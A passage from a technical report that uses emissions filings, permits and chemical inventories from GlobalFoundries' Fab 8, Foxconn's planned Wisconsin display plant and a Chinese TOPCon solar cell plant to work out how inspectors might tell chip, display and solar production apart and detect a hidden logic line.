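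The ratios between gases therefore depend partly on EPA's tables. Fab 8 reported emitting about seven times as much CHF3 as c-C4F8. But EPA (2024) assumes that 42% of CHF3 leaves a 300 mm etching chamber unreacted, compared with 18% of c-C4F8. The fab would therefore have used only about three times as much CHF3, if abatement treated the same share of both gases and little of either formed as a by-product. The revised factors in eCFR's *Table I-4 to Subpart I of Part 98* lower the CHF3 figure to 37%, which would reduce reported CHF3 emissions by 12% with no change at the plant.

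Abatement matters even more. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Table I–16 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2014) sets the default destruction rate for etching at 75% for CF4 and 97% for most other gases. At a 97% destruction rate, lowering the share of gas treated from 100% to 97% almost doubles the release, from 3% of the gas to 5.9%.

Chip companies can also test their stacks instead of using default factors. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2012) proposed this option after the industry's trade association petitioned against the original rule. The agency also proposed dropping methods that required a gas-use figure for each process recipe, partly to address the industry's concerns about sensitive business information. As a result, the public filings contain less process detail than the original rule would have required.

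Two items in the Fab 8 filing depend less on default factors. The first compares actual gas consumption with the amount the company's model predicts from wafer and cleaning counts. The two differed by 1.65%. A hidden line making about 430 wafers a month inside a declared fab would use enough gas to produce a mismatch of that size. To run the same check, an inspector would need the purchase records and wafer counts, and would have to make sure the operator had not adjusted the model to fit.

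The second is the number of abatement units that treat each gas. GlobalFoundries' counts, summed across equipment models, are 182 units for CF4 from etching, 101 for CH3F, 82 for c-C4F8 and 71 for C4F6. The same 182 units treat C2F6, which suggests that C2F6 forms as a by-product throughout the etching area. These counts roughly indicate how many etching chambers the fab has and how many of them use each gas, and they don't change when a burner performs badly.

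Among the gases in the filing, CH3F and C4F6 are the best candidates for markers of a chip fab. EPA has emission factors for both in chipmaking, but its tables for displays (J. J. Keller's *Table I–6 to Subpart I of Part 98*, 2024) and solar cells (also reproduced by J. J. Keller) have no column for either gas. This is at most weak evidence, because a missing factor may only mean that nobody supplied measurements. The quantities are also tiny. At Fab 8's rates, a line starting 1,000 wafers a month would release about 0.8 kilograms of CH3F and 0.1 kilograms of C4F6 a year.

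### Heat-transfer fluids

Fab 8 lost about 4.7 tonnes of fluorinated fluids from its cooling loops, nearly nine times its combined release of all fluorinated process gases except CF4. GlobalFoundries reported losing 2.12 tonnes of FC-3283, 1.49 of FC-40, 0.79 of HFE-7500, 0.19 of HT-200 and 0.09 of Opteon SF10. At the same rate, a line making 1,000 wafers a month would lose about 180 kilograms a year.

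These figures are also better evidence than the ones for process gases because they don't depend on default factors or abatement rates. The company uses a mass balance: it starts with the fluid in stock at the beginning of the year, adds purchases, and subtracts what remains at the end, what went into new equipment and what left the site as waste or product. It assumes the rest evaporated. Errors in stock-taking would still affect the result.

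Chipmakers use the fluids because they don't conduct electricity and stay liquid over a wide range of temperatures. The fluids can cool or warm the electrically charged plate that holds a wafer in an etcher, where a leak of ordinary coolant could cause a short circuit. Chip testers use them too.

These fluids may or may not be a marker of chip fabs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Table I–2 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2014) lists them for electronics as a whole, which includes displays and solar cells. However, the rule's formula for deciding who must report adds 10% to chip plants' process emissions to allow for these fluids, and adds nothing for display or solar plants. EPA evidently expected most losses of the fluids to come from chip fabs. But display makers also run large plasma etchers that need temperature control, and LED makers etch sapphire and gallium nitride in similar machines.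 Ordinary solar cell lines have the least obvious need for the fluids.

Finding several of the fluids near a solar plant would therefore be a good reason to ask questions, but finding them near a display plant would mean little without earlier samples from there. The mixture is also likely to change. The American company 3M sold three of the five fluids, including the two with the largest losses, and announced in 2022 that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025. Fabs will use up their stocks and switch to other suppliers' fluids, so an analyst searching only for FC-3283 and FC-40 could miss a new production line.

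### Leading-edge logic and memory

A leading-edge logic fab should use more etching gas per wafer than Fab 8 because it patterns more layers. EUV partly offsets this, since one exposure can replace several rounds of older lithography and the etching steps between them. TSMC Arizona's report for 2025, the first to cover a full year of output, would be a useful comparison.

Memory fabs are harder to tell from logic fabs, since both start with 300 mm silicon wafers and use the same families of tools. They differ in how much of each step they need. Makers of 3D flash memory stack hundreds of alternating oxide and nitride films, then etch very deep holes through the whole stack, so they should need more deposition gas, more NF3 for cleaning and more carbon-rich etching gas for each patterned layer. Makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers, also etch deep holes for the capacitors that store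 each bit. Logic fabs instead do many different shallow etches to make the transistors and wiring.

The ratio of c-C4F8 and C4F6 to CH3F might distinguish a logic fab from a memory fab. At Fab 8, the combined mass of the two carbon-rich gases was about 0.7 times that of CH3F, and a memory fab would probably have a higher ratio. The same etching abatement treats all three gases, so a fall in its performance would affect them similarly. The test could still fail, because chipmakers change recipes and some new flash-memory etching uses different gases at very low temperatures. Counts of abatement units would also help. Fewer than half of Fab 8's etching abatement units handle c-C4F8 or C4F6, and a flash-memory fab should have a larger share.

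*ForgetMeNot* (Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues, 2025) estimates fluorinated emissions from a chip's area, its lithography and the fab's practices, and applies this model to processors, DRAM and storage. The paper reports that the model comes within 5% of measured emissions from real fabs. However, if those "measured" values came from filings like Fab 8's, the agreement mostly shows that the model can reproduce EPA's defaults. An observer trying to identify an unknown product would also have to run the model in reverse, and many combinations of chip and abatement could give the same emissions totals.

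Some of Basu Roy and colleagues' comparisons also look wrong. They put the climate effect of fluorinated gases from US electronics at one million to ten million times that of the sector's embodied carbon, the carbon dioxide from manufacturing energy and transport. At Fab 8, the process gases and cooling fluids together had less than five times the climate effect of the fuel burned on site. Including the carbon dioxide from generating the fab's electricity would make that ratio even lower.

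GlobalFoundries answered "Semiconductor" when asked what the fab manufactures, which doesn't identify it as a logic fab. A memory maker would give the same answer, and an LED maker could too, because EPA counts LEDs as semiconductors.

### Tungsten, germanium and hafnium

Some of the materials most specific to advanced chips are missing from the filing because they aren't greenhouse gases. Tungsten hexafluoride is used to deposit tungsten in the contacts to transistors. Germane, a compound of germanium and hydrogen, supplies germanium for silicon-germanium layers. Logic makers have long used these layers to strain transistor channels, which makes the transistors faster, and in the newest processes they also grow them as temporary spacers between stacked silicon sheets. Hafnium chloride or metal-organic hafnium compounds supply hafnium for the insulating layer under the transistor's gate.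 Most logic processes have used hafnium in this layer since about the 45- or 28-nanometre generation.

The table estimates how much metal ends up in simple films covering a whole wafer. The film thicknesses are illustrative.

| Metal | Assumed film | Metal per wafer | At 26,000 wafers a month | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 100 nm of tungsten | 140 mg | 3.6 kg | Flash memory and DRAM |
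| Germanium | Three 10 nm layers, 30% germanium | 3.4 mg | 90 g | Radio chips, some DRAM |
| Hafnium | 2 nm of hafnium oxide | 1.2 mg | 30 g | Some DRAM |

Purchases would be several times larger because much of the vapour never sticks to the wafer, but a single cylinder or canister might still last a small line for months.

Tungsten is the easiest to detect but the weakest evidence of a logic fab, because flash-memory makers use so much of it to connect memory cells. Germanium is stronger evidence, especially if a plant buys enough to grow layers across whole wafers. Hafnium would be hard to explain at a display, solar or LED plant but wouldn't rule out DRAM. Inspectors could check gas cabinets and supplier records for all three. Air samples would be a poor way to find them because tungsten hexafluoride reacts with moisture and germane burns in the abatement units, so both end up mainly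 as solids or in scrubber water.

### The reporting programme since 2025

Chip fabs may soon no longer have to submit filings like this one. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed ending the reporting duty for most kinds of plant. If the agency adopted the proposal unchanged, no industry would have to submit 2025 data, according to an EPA fact sheet (2025). Manufacturing Dive lists electronics manufacturing among the programme's 47 categories.

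In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and left the rest of the proposal for later decisions. The overhaul was still pending in August. Santarsiero (2026) found in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* that many oil and gas companies had publicly asked EPA to keep the programme, even as the industry lobbied to weaken its methane rules. Chip plants still had to file their 2025 reports by 30 October unless EPA completed the repeal first.

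Losing that year's data would make a baseline much harder to build, because it is the first full year of production at TSMC Arizona and, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, the first year to which the revised factors apply.

New York has created a partial substitute. ALL4's *New York Finalizes the Mandatory GHG Reporting Rule* describes a state programme for companies that emit more than 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, with first reports, covering 2026, due in June 2027. Fab 8 reported 141,849 tonnes for 2024, well above that threshold. French (2025), in *New York finalizes emissions-reporting requirements*, notes that the governor has presented the programme as a way to make up for federal cuts. The programme won't cover plants in Arizona or Fab 8's 2025 emissions.

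Small lines can also fall below such programmes' reporting thresholds. At Fab 8's emissions per wafer, a stand-alone line making 1,000 wafers a month would emit about 5,400 tonnes a year, well below New York's threshold. The federal threshold is 25,000 tonnes, but chip plants calculate whether they meet it using factors that assume no abatement, so a line making only about 1,200 wafers a month would reach it. If the line were inside a plant that already reports, the threshold would make no difference. The operator would either add the line's gases to the plant's total, where they might pass for ordinary use, or leave them out of the report.

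## A large display plant: the Foxconn permits in Wisconsin

In October 2017 Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract electronics manufacturer, announced a very large liquid-crystal display (LCD) plant in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The state approved the plant's main air permits and water supply in April 2018. Foxconn never built the plant, so the figures below come from its design.

The permits are still worth using, because public data on single display plants are scarce. The environmental group NRDC pointed out in *The Impact a Wisconsin LCD Plant May Have on the Great Lakes* that the United States had no other plant of this type, and that most of Foxconn's factories were in China, where the company didn't have to disclose what contaminants they might release.

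Display makers group their plants into numbered generations by the size of the glass sheets they handle. Foxconn's contract with the state specified Generation 10.5, which means sheets of 2.94 by 3.37 metres. The plant would have covered each sheet with thin-film transistors, the small switches that control how much light passes through each coloured dot on the screen.

*Draft Air Pollution Control Permits*, a fact sheet from the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, describes the four parts of the project. The display fab would have had its own water purification, wastewater treatment, and chemical and gas storage. A nitrogen plant would have cooled and distilled air to make nitrogen, oxygen and argon, and piped them around the campus. An energy facility would have supplied heating, cooling and steam, with a substation and emergency generators. A fourth plant would have added LED lights,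 plastic films and metal frames to the finished panels.

Most of this equipment would be normal at a logic fab too. The assembly plant and a glass works are more distinctive. The permit documents mention a glass works on the campus, though Foxconn hadn't applied for a permit for it by April 2018. Glass sheets of this size are hard to move by road, so suppliers usually build next to the largest display plants. A glass furnace next door is good evidence of display production, but it doesn't rule out a chip line in the same building as the displays.

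The size of the site is less helpful for telling a display plant from a logic fab. *Foxconn Company Profile* (2018), a City of Milwaukee report, gives 20 to 22 million square feet of floor space on about 1,200 acres, only slightly more land than TSMC has in Phoenix.

### What Foxconn built instead

Urban Milwaukee's *State To Review Foxconn Air, Water Permits* recounts that Foxconn publicly committed to a smaller Generation 6 fab in early 2019, after reports that it was backing away from making televisions in Wisconsin. It didn't build that fab either. The Wisconsin DNR's project page, *Wisconsin Foxconn Technology Group development project*, then lists a 220,000-square-foot factory for stamping metal cases and assembling premade circuit boards, followed by a data centre. The first phase needed to discharge only about 20,000 gallons of wastewater a day, from offices and assembly buildings.

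In October 2020 the state's economic development agency refused Foxconn's tax credits on the grounds that the company had failed to carry out the project (WEDC, 2020). By September 2025 Microsoft was building an AI data centre on the site (Redman, 2025, *Racine releases records showing Microsoft data center would use 8 million gallons*).

The city of Racine has approval to supply the area with up to 7 million gallons of Lake Michigan water a day. In 2025 it supplied an average of about 70,000 gallons a day, according to the city, or 1% of the approved volume.

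An analyst who counted display plants from permits alone would have included one that didn't exist. Readings from the supply meter would have revealed the mistake. The air agency's files probably would have too, because the site's yearly emissions filings for 2018 to 2024 appear to be notices that it was below the reporting threshold.

### Water and cooling

The 7 million gallons (26,500 cubic metres) a day also covered other users. Midwest Environmental Advocates' *City of Racine Diversion Challenge* puts Foxconn's share at 5.8 million gallons. *Foxconn Company Profile* says that 2.7 million of the 7 million would not return to the lake. Foxconn's cooling towers would evaporate 2.1 million, its manufacturing would consume 0.4 million, and other users would consume the rest. Together, the two sources imply that the plant would take in 5.8 million gallons a day, consume 2.5 million and return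 3.3 million.

| Million gallons a day | Supplied | Consumed | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | 5.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Other users | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Whole area | 7.0 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

The Foxconn plant would have taken only 22% more water than NIST forecast for the first phase of TSMC Arizona, although a plant of this kind processes hundreds of times as much substrate area. Total water use is therefore a poor way to tell a big display plant from a logic fab.

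Foxconn would have consumed 43% of its supply, compared with 20% in the Arizona forecast. That gap isn't a reliable way to tell the plants apart, because recycling raises the consumed share at any plant. The share can also be high where there is no fab. Wisconsin DNR's *2026 Documentation of Reporting Requirements for the City of Racine Diversion* (2026) shows that users in the area consumed 64% of the small amount of water they received in 2025.

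Evaporating 2.1 million gallons (7,950 cubic metres) a day would remove about 220 megawatts of heat. The permit file's air and water pages don't convert this to an electrical load, but the heat method gives a rough estimate. If the towers removed all the heat from the plant's electricity use, the load would be about 220 megawatts. If they removed only 70% of it, as evaporation apparently did at TSMC's subsidiaries in 2025, it would be about 315 megawatts. Both figures could be too high, because the towers might also have removed some heat from burning gas.

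A load of that size would have been obvious to the utility and partly visible from outside. *Foxconn Company Profile* reports that the regional grid company planned new high-voltage lines and a substation for the project, at a cost of $117–120 million.

In June 2018, after receiving its permits, Foxconn announced that it would recycle almost all its process water. Only domestic wastewater would then have gone to Racine's treatment works, so sewer samples would have contained no process chemicals. If the plant had reused all 3.3 million gallons a day it had planned to return, its supply would have fallen to about 2.5 million gallons a day, with no change in output or cooling.

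### Fuel, solvents and acids

Foxconn's air permits allowed much higher emissions than TSMC's. *Hearing Summary and Response to Comments* (Wright, 2018) gives the state's answers to the public and to EPA. Wright, the state engineer who handled the permits, puts the campus's potential greenhouse-gas emissions at 942,884 US tons (907 kg each) of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Potential emissions are what the equipment could emit under the permit, usually well above a plant's actual emissions.

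Most of the total must come from fuel. One public comment cites a company estimate of more than 700,000 tons, excluding fluorinated gases. If all 700,000 tons were carbon dioxide from natural gas, the campus would burn gas at an average rate of 400 megawatts, compared with about 15 at GlobalFoundries' Fab 8. Boilers rarely run at full power all year, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. A display campus like this one should still have far more boiler capacity than a logic fab.

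The boilers also put the plant into a stricter class of permit. Because they could burn fuel at more than 250 million British thermal units an hour (73 megawatts), the threshold for a major source was 100 tons a year of any regulated pollutant, and the state reviewed the project as one. TSMC kept the first two phases of its Arizona plant below the equivalent limits.

Wright's response gives no annual totals for nitrogen oxides, solvents or ammonia. It refers readers to the preliminary determination for permit 18-JJW-036, the state's technical analysis of the display fab. FOX6's *Wisconsin DNR approves 4 air permits for Foxconn* reports the state's estimate that the factory would raise solvent vapours and nitrogen oxides by about 4% in Racine County. The Milwaukee Business Journal's much smaller figure, 21 tons of solvent vapour a year, is for Foxconn's initial operations, not the fab.

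The limits on individual chemicals are more informative. EPA asked where the plant's glycol ethers came from, and Wright named one compound, diethylene glycol diethyl ether, and six processes that would emit it. The permit capped use of regulated glycol ethers at 38,966 pounds a month, or about 234 tons a year, and required oxidisers that destroy at least 98% of the vapour. If all 234 tons evaporated, about 4.7 tons would reach the air. At 95% destruction, 11.7 tons would, which is above the 10-ton major-source threshold.

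Diethylene glycol diethyl ether might help identify a display plant. Its use on this scale would be unusual in a logic fab, where photoresists mostly use other solvents. But it wouldn't help find a logic line inside a display plant.

The six processes are numbered 12, 18, 19, 22, 28 and 29, and the main sources of hydrogen fluoride are 13, 14, 23 and 24. In both groups the numbers form pairs that differ by ten, which suggests that Foxconn planned two nearly identical phases. An inspector looking for an extra line could check such a list for any process with no counterpart in the other phase and ask for an explanation.

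### Separating NF3 from SF6

Wright also gives the greenhouse gas total without NF3, which is 889,929 tons. Wisconsin's rules don't define NF3 as a greenhouse gas, but the state had first included it by mistake. The correction lets us work out the plant's expected NF3 emissions.

The difference between the two totals is 52,955 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. At the time, EPA counted each ton of NF3 as 17,200 tons of carbon dioxide, so

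52,955 ÷ 17,200 = 3.1 tons of NF3.

Elsewhere Wright says the plant would emit about 5.6 tons of NF3 and SF6 a year, based on a similar plant in Asia. This must be the combined figure, because 5.6 tons of NF3 alone would have added about 96,000 tons to the greenhouse total. Subtracting the NF3 leaves about 2.5 tons of SF6. At EPA's factor of 22,800, that equals about 57,000 tons of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the NF3.

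The two gases therefore make up about 12% of the greenhouse gas total. The state also expected the plant to emit CF4, but the amount is harder to estimate. If fuel accounts for at least 700,000 tons of CO2 equivalent, at most about 132,000 tons remain for CF4, N2O and everything else. If all of that were CF4, it would equal 18 tons of the gas itself.

The plant's expected emissions were 2.8 tonnes of NF3 and 2.3 tonnes of SF6, a ratio of 1.2 to 1, whereas Fab 8 reported about 68 times as much NF3 as SF6. This difference is large enough to help identify display production, even allowing for the uncertainty in both sets of figures.

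Abatement is the main uncertainty. The draft permit required the plant to remove 75% of its NF3. Foxconn objected that the gas wasn't on the state's list, and Wright dropped the requirement. If the 3.1-ton figure was calculated with 75% removal, the plant would release about 12 tons without it, and the ratio would rise to almost 5 to 1, still far below Fab 8's. But a display maker that etched with NF3 instead of SF6 wouldn't show this signature.

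The state limited the plant's hourly fluoride emissions and required stack tests for three years after each phase opened, but those tests wouldn't have shown how much NF3 and SF6 it released. EPA's test methods for fluoride detect compounds that break down in water, and both gases barely dissolve in it. A plant could release tonnes of them and still report little fluoride.

### Why display plants release this mixture

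The mixture follows from how display makers build transistors on glass. A common process uses five masks to shape a series of films. Machines first deposit a metal film and etch it into lines. They then cover the whole sheet with silicon nitride as an insulator, amorphous silicon as the switching layer, and a thin layer of silicon doped with phosphorus. A second metal film makes the remaining contacts, another nitride layer protects the transistor, and a transparent conductor forms the electrode for each dot.

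The silicon and silicon nitride films are made from silane, with ammonia added for the nitride. The films are thin, but the glass sheets are very large. If the nitride totals 0.65 micrometres and the silicon 0.25 micrometres, each square metre of glass carries about 2.2 grams of film. A plant processing 90,000 sheets a month would then deposit about 24 tonnes a year on the glass.

If the chamber walls collected as much material as the glass, the cleaning reaction alone would require about 56 tonnes of NF3 a year. Actual cleaning uses more because some of the fluorine does not react with the film.

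The emissions estimate gives a similar quantity. If 3% of the NF3 came through the cleaning units unreacted, 2.8 tonnes of emissions would mean the plant used about 93 tonnes without abatement, or about 370 tonnes if abatement removed 75% of the unreacted gas. Fab 8 probably fed about 173 tonnes to its remote cleaning units in 2024. A large display plant could therefore receive less or more NF3 than a logic fab, so deliveries of the gas wouldn't distinguish the two.

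SF6 suits etching silicon and nitride on large sheets because it supplies a lot of fluorine and etches them quickly. Features on a television panel are usually a few micrometres wide, about a hundred times wider than the finest features on a modern chip. Display makers also often want sloping edges, so that the next film covers them without breaking. They therefore have little need for carbon-rich etching gases such as c-C4F8.

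Display makers etch most of the metal films with liquids. Phosphoric acid mixtures dissolve aluminium, peroxide mixtures dissolve copper, and oxalic acid is a common etchant for the transparent conductor. The sheets travel on rollers under sprays of etchant, developer, stripper (which removes used photoresist) and rinse water. Every sheet carries some liquid into the next bath, so the plant must keep replacing chemicals and treating contaminated rinse water.

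A second sheet of glass carries the colour filters. Manufacturers coat it with pigmented photoresists, develop each colour separately and leave the patterned resist on the glass. These steps add solvent and developer use that a logic fab making processors doesn't have.

### Use per square metre of glass

The permits don't establish how much glass the plant would have processed. Generation 10.5 plants typically have capacities of about 90,000 to 120,000 sheets a month, so the table uses both figures. It counts only the sheets that carry transistors and attributes the whole campus's totals to them.

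| Per square metre of glass | 90,000 sheets a month | 120,000 sheets a month |
|---|---|---|
| City water | 750 litres | 560 litres |
| Electricity, estimated from cooling | 180–260 kWh | 135–195 kWh |
| NF3 released | 0.26 g | 0.20 g |
| SF6 released | 0.21 g | 0.16 g |

At 20,000 wafers a month, the forecast for TSMC Arizona's first phase works out at about 380,000 litres of water and 61,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per square metre of silicon. Logic production therefore uses hundreds of times as much of both as display production for the same area. Some of the difference arises because logic chips need more layers. Assuming 70 masks for logic and five for the display, logic still uses roughly 35 to 50 times as much water per mask.

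SF6 doesn't follow this pattern. Fab 8 released 0.22 grams per square metre, about the same as the display design, while its NF3 release was 15 grams, roughly 60 to 80 times the display figure. The similarity in SF6 may reflect abatement more than the processes, since Fab 8's calculation probably assumes that its etching burners destroy almost all the SF6 they treat.

These rates are rough because the water and cooling figures include module assembly and offices, the gas figures come from an unnamed plant in Asia, and nobody can check either against meters in Wisconsin. Meter readings from a working Generation 10.5 plant would be a much better baseline. An inspector would need readings for that plant alone, because a panel maker's company-wide average mixes old and new lines, large and small sheets, and LCD with OLED.

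### How OLED lines differ

In an organic light-emitting diode (OLED) display, each dot emits its own light, so the panel needs no backlight or liquid crystal. The transistors must supply a steady current, not just hold a voltage. Amorphous silicon does this poorly, so makers of phone screens usually melt it briefly with a laser so it crystallizes. Many also add a metal-oxide transistor, and makers of OLED televisions generally use metal oxide alone.

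These transistors take more layers. If water use rose in proportion, a line with 10 to 15 masks instead of five would need two to three times as much water per square metre as the LCD design, or about 1.1 to 2.3 cubic metres. A plant's total use might not rise, because many phone-screen plants process smaller sheets. A Generation 6 sheet, the size Foxconn turned to in 2019, has less than a third of the area of a Generation 10.5 sheet.

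The chemistry is also closer to that of chipmaking. Laser-crystallised transistors need doping with boron or phosphorus, often by ion implantation, in which a machine fires charged atoms into the silicon. Both laser-crystallised and metal-oxide transistors need silicon dioxide films, which manufacturers commonly deposit from silane and N2O. An OLED plant may therefore release much more N2O than an ordinary LCD plant, and it may use gases such as CHF3 or c-C4F8 to etch contact holes in the oxide.

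The light-emitting materials add little to the wastewater because machines heat them in a vacuum until they evaporate, and the vapour condenses on the glass, often after passing through a fine metal stencil. Flexible panels then get a seal of alternating organic and inorganic films. The inorganic films are usually silicon nitride or a similar material, so this step requires more cleaning with NF3.

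A logic line would be easier to hide in an OLED plant than in an LCD plant, because an OLED plant's operator already has reasons to buy dopant gases, run implanters and etch oxide.

### Logic chemicals a display plant already uses

The table shows which substances an operator could explain as part of normal production. It describes typical lines, and individual plants vary.

| Substance | Amorphous-silicon LCD line | OLED line | Value as evidence of logic |
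|---|---|---|---|
| TMAH, silane, ammonia, NF3 | Large amounts | Large amounts | Almost none |
| SF6 | Common | Common | Almost none |
| Phosphine | Yes | Often | Almost none |
| Copper | Common in large panels | In some | Weak |
| Boron dopant gases | Little need | Common with laser-crystallised silicon | Useful only at an LCD plant |
| N2O | Little need | Common | Useful only at an LCD plant |
| c-C4F8 | Little need | Possible | Weak |
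| CH3F, C4F6 | Unusual | Unusual | Moderate |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Unusual | Unusual | Strong for chips, but not for logic alone |
| Cobalt plating waste, germane, hafnium compounds | Unusual | Unusual | Strong |

An LCD plant that started buying boron gases and N2O might just be converting a line to OLED or metal-oxide transistors. If so, it should also be ordering lasers, evaporation machines or metal-oxide sputtering targets, and an inspector could look for those orders.

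A display plant can use silicon wafers without making the circuits on them. Some display companies make tiny OLED screens for headsets on wafers up to 300 mm across. A separate foundry normally makes the transistors first, and the display company adds the light-emitting layers. An inspector who found wafers in such a plant would need to check whether they had arrived with finished circuits, and whether the plant had the lithography and etching machines to make its own.

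## A crystalline-silicon solar cell plant

Solar cell plants receive hundreds of millions of silicon wafers, so a delivery of wafers would attract less attention there than at a display plant. But solar wafers are thin squares, and the machines that process them can't make chips on round wafers.

*大族激光科技（张家港）有限公司年产 3.8GW TOPCon 电池片项目* (2024) is the environmental impact report for a cell plant that Han's Laser, a maker of laser equipment, planned in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China. The plan was for eight production lines with a total capacity of 3.8 gigawatts of cells a year. Hanwha's *Qcells begins solar cell manufacturing* (2026) gives a similar planned capacity, 3.3 gigawatts, for a factory in Georgia. Qcells, a large panel maker, began making cells there in June 2026, according to the same source.

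The Zhangjiagang plant would make TOPCon cells, in which an extremely thin oxide layer and a film of doped silicon under the rear metal contacts reduce electrical losses. The figures below are forecasts for a full year of 8,400 working hours.

| | Per year | Per m² of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 495 million (16.4 million m²) | – |
| City water | 2.23 million m³ | 136 litres |
| Purified water | 1.40 million m³ | 85 litres |
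| Wastewater | 1.82 million m³ | 111 litres |
| Electricity | 280 GWh | 17 kWh |
| Hydrogen peroxide, 30% | 9,109 tonnes | 556 g |
| Sodium hydroxide, 45% | 4,544 tonnes | 277 g |
| Hydrofluoric acid, 49% | 3,180 tonnes | 194 g |
| Hydrochloric acid, 36% | 1,514 tonnes | 92 g |
| Ammonia | 252 tonnes | 15 g |
| N2O | 140 tonnes | 8.5 g |
| Silane | 124 tonnes | 7.6 g |
| Silver paste | 60 tonnes | 3.7 g |

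The plant would take in about 6,400 cubic metres of water per working day, roughly a third of the forecast for the first phase of TSMC Arizona. Its average electrical load would be 33 megawatts, compared with 119 in Arizona. Per square metre of product, the Arizona forecast is nearly 3,000 times as high for water and about 3,600 times as high for electricity.

The heat check works well here, since evaporating the undischarged water would remove about 33 megawatts and electricity and gas supply about 37. But only about half of the evaporation comes from the cooling towers, so an analyst who looked only at them would estimate the load at about 17 megawatts. Most of the rest comes from hot baths, dryers and scrubbers.

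An inspector could judge whether a plant's figures are normal by comparing them with *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems 2026*, from the International Energy Agency's solar power programme (IEA PVPS). It lists the materials, energy and emissions for each stage of production. The silicon data come mainly from 83 factory assessments, and those for cell plants represent about 7% of world capacity. The data may understate typical electricity use because manufacturers submitted the assessments for French tenders that reward a low carbon footprint.

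IEA PVPS lists a square metre of wafer 130 micrometres thick at 295 grams, which scales to 306 grams at the 135 micrometres used at Zhangjiagang. Dividing that plant's wafer tonnage by its declared area gives 313 grams, about 2% more. This close agreement supports the declared area, on which every figure per square metre depends.

### From bare wafer to finished cell

The wafers arrive with saw damage. Machines wash them in sodium hydroxide and hydrogen peroxide, then etch them in hot sodium hydroxide. The alkali dissolves some crystal planes faster than others and leaves pyramids 1 to 5 micrometres across, which trap light. The dissolved silicon becomes sodium silicate, and hydrogen bubbles off. A bath of hydrochloric and hydrofluoric acid then removes traces of metal and oxide.

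Next, the wafers go into a furnace at 800 to 1,050°C with boron trichloride and oxygen. Boron enters the front surface and creates the junction that separates electric charges. The reaction leaves a boron-rich glass on the wafer and releases chlorine gas. A laser drives extra boron into the places where the metal contacts will go. Hydrofluoric acid then strips the glass from the back and edges, and an alkaline bath smooths the back.

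On the smoothed back, another furnace grows the thin oxide and deposits silicon from silane at about 600°C. Phosphorus oxychloride then dopes this silicon film. More hydrofluoric acid and alkali remove unwanted glass and the silicon that has spread around to the front.

The last coatings are aluminium oxide, made from trimethylaluminium and steam, and silicon nitride, made from silane and ammonia. The machines can add N2O to put oxygen in the front coating. Screen printers then apply silver paste in lines about 30 micrometres wide, and a furnace fires the paste so that it makes contact with the silicon.

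| Step | Released to exhaust each year, before treatment | Ends up in wastewater or solid waste |
|---|---|---|
| Texturing | Alkaline mist, hydrogen, a little acid vapour | Sodium silicate, fluoride, chloride |
| Boron diffusion | 3.0 tonnes of chlorine | Chloride |
| Stripping the boron glass | 7.0 tonnes of fluoride | Fluoride, dissolved glass |
| Silicon deposition | Silane, which burns to 6.4 tonnes of silica | Silica dust |
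| Phosphorus diffusion | 2.1 tonnes of chlorine, some phosphorus oxide | Chloride, phosphate |
| Nitride deposition | Silane, which burns to 57 tonnes of silica; 76 tonnes of ammonia; 14 tonnes of N2O | Silica dust, ammonium salts |
| Printing and firing | 17 tonnes of solvent vapour | Used screens with silver on them |
| Washing graphite wafer holders | 8.3 tonnes of fluoride | Fluoride |

N2O near a TOPCon plant is poor evidence of a hidden logic line, because the solar plant may emit the gas itself. Han's Laser assumes that 10% of its N2O passes through unreacted and counts it as nitrogen oxides. If the burners don't destroy this N2O, the plant would release about a quarter as much as GlobalFoundries' Fab 8.

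### Fluoride sludge, nitrogen and chlorine

The hydrofluoric acid used each year contains 1,481 tonnes of fluorine. Han's Laser expects 1,472 tonnes to end up in sludge, 7 tonnes in treated wastewater and 1.2 tonnes in the air. If all the fluorine in the sludge became calcium fluoride, trucks would have to remove about 3,000 tonnes of the compound a year, not counting the water in the sludge.

The 7 tonnes in the wastewater average about 5.6 milligrams of fluoride per litre leaving the fluoride treatment system, and China's national standard for solar cell plants allows 8. Fluoride from a small logic line would be hard to notice in either the sludge or the water. At Fab 8's estimated rate, the NF3 for 1,000 wafers a month would contain about 5 tonnes of fluorine a year, or 0.4% of what the cell plant already uses.

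Acid scrubbers would catch most of the unreacted ammonia, leaving about 4.6 tonnes to reach the air and about 58 tonnes of nitrogen in the scrubber water. Most plants could treat this water and discharge it to a sewer, but this one is in the Lake Tai basin, where local rules restrict new nitrogen and phosphorus discharges. The plant is therefore designed to evaporate the scrubber water from the silane burners and phosphorus furnaces, reuse the condensate and send the residue away as hazardous waste. A sewer sample would miss much of the plant's nitrogen and phosphorus because of these rules rather than its product.

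Almost all the chlorine comes from hydrochloric acid and leaves as chloride in wastewater. The diffusion furnaces produce chlorine gas, a more distinctive form, and about 1.5 tonnes of it would leave the stacks each year.

### How far the air figures can be trusted

An American permit gives very different figures for some of the same substances. *Statement of Basis* (Nasol, 2024) explains why South Carolina permitted a cell and panel factory that Silfab Solar planned in Fort Mill. The *Construction Permit Application*, from the files of the state environment department (SCDES), gives the two phases a combined capacity of 46,800 cells an hour, about 80% of the rate at Zhangjiagang.

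Silfab's plant could produce up to 177 tonnes of hydrogen chloride vapour a year before scrubbing. The forecast for the Zhangjiagang plant's process baths is about 0.05 tonnes, more than 3,000 times less. Fluoride differs much less, at 8.4 tonnes for Silfab and about 20 for Zhangjiagang. Silfab's consultants assumed the highest expected use of materials, but that can't explain such a large gap when both plants use the same acid. At least one of the hydrogen chloride estimates must rest on a poor assumption about evaporation, so neither is a safe baseline for judging a third plant.

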